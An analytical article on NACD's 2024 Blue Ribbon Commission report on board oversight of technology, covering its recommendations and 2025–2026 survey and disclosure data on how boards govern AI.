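| Expected value | Management's forecast of how many questions the chatbot would settle without a call to staff, and the actual number |
| Progress | Customers reached so far, delays and the reasons for them |
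| Cost | Money spent, cost per conversation and the likely cost of serving all customers |
| Data | Which policy documents the chatbot uses, and how many are out of date |
| Responsibility | The name of the executive who answers for the chatbot |
| Accuracy | The share of wrong answers in a sample that staff check each month, with serious errors listed separately |
| Changes | Results of the same test before and after each update from the supplier |
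| Harm | Complaints, customers who lost money or cover, and how long the company took to put things right |

The rows from expected value to responsibility follow recommendation 7. The rows on accuracy, changes and harm are additions, and without them the chatbot could look like a success while misleading thousands of people. Ahmed, who heads the responsible AI office at the technology company Infosys, similarly argues in an article for NACD that leaders need to understand an AI system well enough to prevent misuse and detect drift. Drift occurs when the system starts to do something other than what they intended.

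Kenny and Denzel also want metrics to support any executive pay that depends on technology. Pearl Meyer's *Technology Oversight and the Role of the Compensation Committee* (2024), also in the report's toolkit, is meant to help directors design such incentives. Directors need to choose the measure carefully, because if the insurer paid a bonus for the share of inquiries the chatbot handled, its managers would gain by making it harder to reach a person.

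### Strategy and protected investment

Recommendation 8 is that boards should treat technology as a core part of long-term strategy. Directors should discuss emerging technologies more than once a year, watch how competitors use them, and test management's assumptions against several scenarios. Before approving a major change, they should check that the company has the people, systems and money to carry it out. One commissioner described a company that planned to become a different type of business. Before the board approved the plan, the company reassessed its managers, the board's leaders, its IT staff and its technical debt (the work it had put off by taking shortcuts in its systems).

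The most specific advice concerns investment. Kenny and Denzel describe three time horizons: the next quarter, the next year, and three to five years. Commissioners had seen large companies cut long-term experiments as soon as a crisis came. One suggested that companies trade off investments only against others in the same horizon. If the insurer had a bad quarter and needed to save $2 million, it would put off spending planned for that quarter rather than cut a four-year project to rebuild its claims system.

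This would protect projects that are easy to cut because their benefits are far off. It could also protect projects that no longer make sense, and a company short of cash may have to break the rule. AI models change so fast that a four-year plan built around one would soon be out of date. The board would do better to protect the goal, such as settling claims faster, and let management change the product.

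### Open discussion and the board's time

Recommendation 9 asks the chair, the chief executive and other board leaders to create a "penalty-free culture", in which directors and managers can question old assumptions and admit they don't know something. One commissioner said board meetings are no place for "gotcha" moments. This matters for AI because engineers often can't say why a language model gave a particular answer, and a manager who is afraid to admit this may invent a reason. But however frank executives are about what their systems do to customers, the board still has to hold them responsible for it.

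Kenny and Denzel also suggest "blue sky" conversations, perhaps at a dinner before a meeting or at an off-site. A guest speaker introduces a technology, and the group imagines what the company could do with it, ignoring the company's current limits. They then ask why the idea might or might not work, and eventually decide whether it belongs in the long-term plan. Management should be free to run early experiments and bring back unexpected results.

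All this takes time, and commissioners said that agendas were already crowded and mostly devoted to the past. Recommendation 10 offers two ways to make room. The first comes from a board that color-coded the previous year's agenda items as hindsight or foresight, calculated the share of each, and adjusted its plans for the next year. The second is zero-based agenda setting, in which directors imagine throwing out the usual agenda and decide what they would put in a new one. Boards can also hold extra meetings between the scheduled ones.

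NACD's *Navigating Disruption* (2024), a tool for setting agendas, also suggests that the lead director or chair meet one-on-one with each director once or twice a year. It suggests that boards reconsider their technology priorities twice a year, or quarterly if necessary.

The published text gives little guidance on what to drop, beyond "check-the-box" discussions of compliance, and boards can't skip work that the law or stock exchange rules require. Color-coding also has a drawback for AI, because a review of the chatbot's mistakes would count as hindsight even though it may be the best guide to whether the company should expand the system.

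### Adoption and caution

Kenny's statement that failing to adopt emerging technology is now the biggest technology risk goes further than the recommendations, where several commissioners say only that taking no technology risk is itself a risk. Few directors would dispute that, but Kenny ranks slow adoption above data breaches, faulty products and lost trust, and NACD's release gives no evidence for this ranking. The ranking may be right for a retailer losing customers to faster rivals, but for a hospital choosing an AI system to read scans, a bad system could easily do more damage than a year's delay.

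In their letter, Denzel and Kenny try to reconcile adoption with trust by treating trust as part of what a company sells. They write that companies must use technology to create both value and trust, and that people can no longer be "naively optimistic" about it. On this view, caution protects the profits that adoption is meant to bring. As safeguards, the report recommends that boards and managers discuss trust before they commit to a technology, that management try it on a small scale, and that directors follow its progress.

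This works best when the company can reverse the experiment. The insurer can try its chatbot on 50,000 customers, correct the mistakes and switch it off, but it can't take back claims histories that it should never have sent to a supplier. Concern for trust also won't restrain a company much if the people it harms aren't its customers. Kenny and Denzel tell boards to ask how the company will balance growth with its values, but they don't say what to do when the two conflict.

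Later advice has leaned toward adoption. In May 2025 NACD held an online session on the report, moderated by Diane Hessan, with Tarun Khanna, Ryan McManus and Laurie Yoler as speakers. According to NACD's summary, speakers repeatedly said that avoiding calculated technology risks was more dangerous than taking them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (2026) similarly advises accounting for "the risk of not moving boldly enough". A board could account for that risk without neglecting trust by asking management to estimate, before each major AI project, what a six-month delay would cost the company, how much harm a serious failure could do, and to whom.

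## How directors responded, from late 2024 to 2026

Most of the public comment on the report came from people who had worked on it. The legal news service Law360 covered the release in *Corporate Boards Must Address Tech, Commission Says*, which presented oversight, insight and foresight as the pillars of a new framework. NACD promoted the report with a 2024 webinar, *Blue Ribbon Commission Report on Technology Leadership*, in which commissioners explained how boards could improve. The moderator and all three speakers at NACD's online session in May 2025 had also sat on the commission. Commissioners can explain what they meant by a recommendation, but they and the four firms that helped with the toolkit are poorly placed to judge whether it works for anyone else.

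There are few independent reactions to the report, and a detailed public review by a director with no connection to the commission or its partners is hard to find. On Energy Central, a website for people in the power industry, a contributor reposted the Harvard text by Kenny and Denzel and added one line suggesting that Nielsen's ratings could become the "Trust Anchor" for the digital world. That comment is about Kenny's company and has little to do with the ten recommendations.

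This doesn't mean that directors disliked the report or ignored it. Only NACD members can read it in full, and directors seldom discuss their own boards in public. There is also little public record of any discussion of the report at meetings of NACD's local chapters. It is easier to find out what boards did about AI.

### What boards had done by mid-2025

NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked which of 13 AI-related activities respondents' boards had carried out, and 146 people answered. NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked the same question, and another 65 answered. Nine of the activities each roughly match a recommendation from the commission, though NACD didn't base the question on the recommendations.

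| Recommendation | What the board had done | Public companies (146 respondents) | Private companies (65 respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Calendars and agendas | Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% | 62% |
| 10. Calendars and agendas | Set aside time in committee meetings | 49% | 38% |
| 3. Data | Requested updates on data governance | 53% | 48% |
| 8. Long-term strategy | Asked management how AI could affect workforce needs | 53% | 62% |
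| 8. Long-term strategy | Reevaluated strategy to take account of AI | 23% | 25% |
| 2. Board structures | Put AI oversight in committee charters | 27% | 18% |
| 2. Board structures | Established a technology committee to oversee AI | 6% | 11% |
| 5. Technology proficiency | Established an AI education plan for directors | 18% | 14% |
| 7. Metrics | Established metrics for management's reports | 6% | 15% |

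The other four activities do not closely match any recommendation. Among public company respondents, 49 percent said their board had assessed the risks of AI, compared with 43 percent among private company respondents. The public and private figures were 36 and 25 percent for adopting an AI governance framework, 23 and 17 percent for auditing where the company used AI, and 9 and 17 percent for approving an annual budget for AI projects. Nothing on NACD's list directly tests recommendations 1, 4, 6 or 9, which cover values, the division of decisions, the evaluation of directors and exploratory discussions.

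Boards had mostly done the easy things. A chair can add AI to the next agenda with an email, but changing a charter usually takes a committee review and a vote, and setting metrics requires directors to decide what they want to know. The gap between discussion and metrics is the most worrying part of the table. Of the 146 public company respondents, 91 said their board had set aside time for AI, while nine (6 percent) said it had set metrics for management's reports. A board without agreed metrics depends on what management chooses to present. The directors of the hypothetical insurer could discuss the chatbot at every meeting and never see an error rate. Some boards probably receive useful figures they didn't ask for, so the share of boards getting such figures may be higher than 6 percent.

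The figure for technology committees matters less because the commission left such committees optional. A board whose existing technology committee had taken on AI might also have answered no. EY counted technology committees at 13 percent of large companies in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2019, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The figure for charters is a fairer test of whether boards followed recommendation 2, although some boards may have charters that cover technology without naming AI.

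Private company boards seem to have done less through committees and more on metrics and budgets. But only ten private company respondents reported setting metrics, so a few different answers would have changed the comparison.

NACD (2025) reached a similar conclusion when it released the public company results that July. It said that AI had become a routine topic for over 60 percent of boards, more than double the 2023 figure, but that few had made it part of their governance structures, strategy or risk monitoring. It advised boards to revise committee charters, clarify responsibilities and adopt clear metrics. These are recommendations 2, 4 and 7 of the 2024 report, which the release didn't mention.

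### What companies told investors

Company filings cover boards whose directors don't answer surveys. EY reviewed filings that 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, had made by July 31, 2025. Niemann, who leads EY's forum for audit committees, reports that about 40 percent (32 companies) said they had made at least one board committee responsible for AI, up from 11 percent (roughly nine) in 2024. The share that mentioned AI as part of the board's oversight of risk rose from 16 to 48 percent.

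Companies most often chose the audit committee to oversee AI. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025), a summary of the same review, puts the share that did so at 21 percent. According to Niemann, these companies were less likely to write AI into the committee's charter than companies that chose another committee, and they usually disclosed less about what the committee did. A busy audit committee could easily give little attention to an AI duty that isn't in its charter.

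Most companies are well behind this group. The voting adviser ISS reviewed filings from more than 3,000 companies and found that only 245, about 8 percent, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI, according to Morrison (2026) in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*. Disclosures about AI governance, including directors' AI expertise, came mainly from a few industries.

These counts also depend on what the researchers accept as oversight. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a McKinsey finding that 39 percent of Fortune 100 boards had some form of AI oversight, which could be a committee, an ethics board or a single director with AI expertise. EY used a narrower definition and got about the same result. The disclosures are voluntary, so a company may oversee AI carefully without reporting it, or add a sentence to its filing and change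 little else.

### Skills and recruitment

Published figures on directors' AI expertise seem to contradict one another. Niemann found that 44 percent of EY's companies mentioned AI in describing directors' qualifications, up from 26 percent in 2024. According to Morrison's more detailed summary, 35 percent of the companies said at least one director had AI expertise, and 15 percent listed it as something the board was looking for. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in its release *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* that only 2.7 percent of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5 percent in 2021.

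Much of the difference arises because EY counts companies and The Conference Board counts directors. If a board of ten has one AI expert, the company counts toward EY's total, but only a tenth of its directors count toward The Conference Board's. EY's companies are also larger, and its examples of AI experience were generous. Most of the companies that added AI to directors' biographies did so for people already on the board. Some of those directors may have learned a lot about AI in a year, while others may have just reworded their old experience.

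The Conference Board found much faster growth in general technology expertise, which rose from 20 to 51 percent of directors over the same four years. Cybersecurity expertise rose from 15 to 27 percent. This is close to the broad proficiency the commission wanted, but the period began three years before the report came out.

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Asked to choose up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen, 71 percent chose AI. But only 27 percent said specialized expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, was very important when they evaluated a board candidate, while 81 percent said the same of fit with the board's culture and ways of working.

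These answers are less contradictory than they look, because a board can want both, and a director who agrees with the commission would rather train the whole board than recruit a specialist. PwC's other results are harder to excuse. Fifty-five percent of directors thought at least one colleague should be replaced. Within that group, 39 percent gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 percent in 2025, but only 36 percent said their board considered skill gaps when planning for new directors, which Recommendation 6 calls for. PwC also found that directors blamed weak board assessments on a lack of candor, which would make skill gaps harder to identify.

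Executives do not rate boards' knowledge of AI any higher. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarizes a Conference Board survey of 130 executives who work on governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, in which 23 percent rated their board as highly AI literate. Boards were learning mainly through discussions at their regular meetings (67 percent), briefings from management or experts (49 percent) and outside advisers (42 percent). Fewer used formal education or recruited AI experts. These practices fall short of the planned program in recommendation 5.

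In 2025, nearly two in five directors told PwC that their board had not had enough education on AI, CIO Dive reported. Boards may have made some progress since then, but PwC asked a different question in 2026, about skills, so the two results don't show a trend.

### Later surveys

NACD organized its *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, which had 192 respondents, around strategy execution, risk and human capital, so it doesn't directly update the table above. Fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI, other emerging technologies and related workforce changes would affect the company's talent strategy and its readiness to carry out its plans (NACD, 2026). In 2025, 53 percent had asked management about AI and future workforce needs. This is not necessarily a decline, since asking a question is much less work than reviewing a talent strategy.

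NACD's results on risk show that directors wanted more forward-looking information on emerging trends. The commission had made the same complaint about board agendas two years earlier. NACD's *2026 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) reports that boards at these companies regularly discussed what AI would mean for the workforce, but directors were less confident that their companies had the necessary talent and leadership.

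Two other surveys from the fall of 2026 had similar results. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, found that audit committees were overseeing AI more while their members were still preparing for the job (reported in Cohn, 2026, *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*). The accounting firm BDO found that boards expected their biggest challenge to be keeping up with AI and other emerging technologies (reported in Jaeger, 2026, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*).

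Directors have also begun to use AI for the board's own work, which the ten recommendations don't cover. Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, based on a survey of members of the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April 2026, describes this use as comparatively new and uneven.

### Whether the report caused any of this

None of these surveys is known to have included a question about whether directors had read the report or changed anything because of it, so the evidence for its influence is mostly timing. The timing is ambiguous because NACD compared 2023 with 2025, and the report came out in between, in October 2024. If most of the growth in AI discussions came before then, the report can't have caused it.

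EY's figures fit the timing better, since the share of companies that gave a committee responsibility for AI almost quadrupled in the year after the report. Kenny and Denzel had also advised boards to consider telling investors about changes to their oversight of technology, so disclosure would be expected to increase if boards took the advice. But companies had other reasons to disclose more. ISS and its competitor Glass Lewis were both examining how boards oversaw AI. The share of EY's companies that listed AI as a separate risk factor in their annual reports rose from 14 to 36 percent in the same year. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risks had risen from 12 to 83 percent. Many boards would have acted without NACD's help because AI was spreading through their companies and investors were asking about it.

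Directors could also get advice elsewhere. The business school INSEAD and KPMG International produced *AI Governance Principles for Boards*, drawing on directors, investors and AI specialists. A director who adopted an idea from KPMG might have found it in those principles, in NACD's toolkit or in a meeting with the company's auditor.

The samples were also small and self-selected. More than 200 NACD members responded to the 2025 public company survey, but only 146 answered this question. Even with random sampling, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way for the 62 percent figure and about 12 for the private company figure. The respondents had joined an organization that trains directors and chosen to fill in its questionnaire, so their boards probably pay more attention to governance than most.

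The low figures are more informative than the high ones because NACD's members were the directors most likely to have seen the report. Only 6 percent of those at public companies said their board had set AI metrics by the time of the survey, so the commission's advice on metrics had not spread far, at least for AI. The advice may have needed more time, since many boards plan their calendars and review their charters once a year.

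For a better test, NACD could ask members whether their board had used the toolkit, then compare the boards that had with similar boards that hadn't. Researchers could also compare how charters changed after October 2024 at companies where commissioners serve, such as Best Buy and Mastercard, with how they changed at competitors. But boards with a commissioner may already have been ahead.

### What NACD did next

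NACD followed up mainly with training and guidance. On the web page for its *2024 Report of the Blue Ribbon Commission* (2024), NACD advertised a Master Class on technology and innovation oversight, which gives directors a way to act on recommendation 5.

NACD's later guidance is more specific about AI. *Implementing AI Governance* (2025) begins with directors agreeing on how AI will affect the company and how much board time it needs. The board then defines its own role and its committees' roles in strategy, risk and capital allocation. After that, it matches directors' skills and education to those duties and creates the structures to carry them out. These steps largely match recommendations 2, 4, 5 and 10, in an order that a board could follow.

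The guide, part of NACD's *Director Essentials* series, also gives examples of how boards improved their discussions. At one technology company, directors questioned the audit firm about productivity gains. That is a good way to begin, because directors know what an audit involves and can tell whether the answer makes sense. The guide keeps the commission's commercial emphasis, aiming to help directors see AI as a way to create business value rather than merely a technology issue.

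*Tuning Corporate Governance for AI Adoption*, an article for NACD's 2025 outlook, predicts that companies will gain little advantage from standard generative AI tools that their competitors can also buy, and that they will need to use their own data and adapt AI to their own business. Many can't do this yet because they manage their data badly. This is a stronger argument for recommendation 3 than the commission's general remarks about the value of data, because it explains why a board should care about data before approving an AI project.

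The annual commissions moved on to other subjects. In October 2025, NACD (2025) released *Building a High-Trust Board–CEO Relationship*, by a commission of 25 with contributions from the same four advisory firms. It advises boards and chief executives to define their roles, communicate regularly and improve how they evaluate each other's work. The release doesn't mention AI, but a chief executive who trusts the board may find it easier to admit that an AI project has gone wrong, which was an aim of recommendation 9.

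NACD chose strategy execution, which its members had named as a top area for improvement, as the topic of its 2026 commission. NACD (2025) had also reported in December that directors were entering 2026 focused on execution, their workforces and technology transformation. NACD (2026) announced the 23-member commission on April 21 and said its work would draw on three earlier reports, including the 2024 technology report. Dorlisa Flur, who served on the technology commission, is a cochair, and Allen, Gleason, Gregory and Koors also returned from that commission. The new members include Jamie Gorelick, lead independent director of Amazon, which develops its own AI models, and Shannon Nash, a partner at Alpha AI.

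The announcement doesn't list AI among the commission's topics, but the plan to track whether the assumptions behind a strategy still hold would suit a company whose strategy depends on AI. NACD gave the commission six months, which pointed to a report around October 2026. There was no clear sign of a public release by early December, and the commission's views on AI are not yet known.
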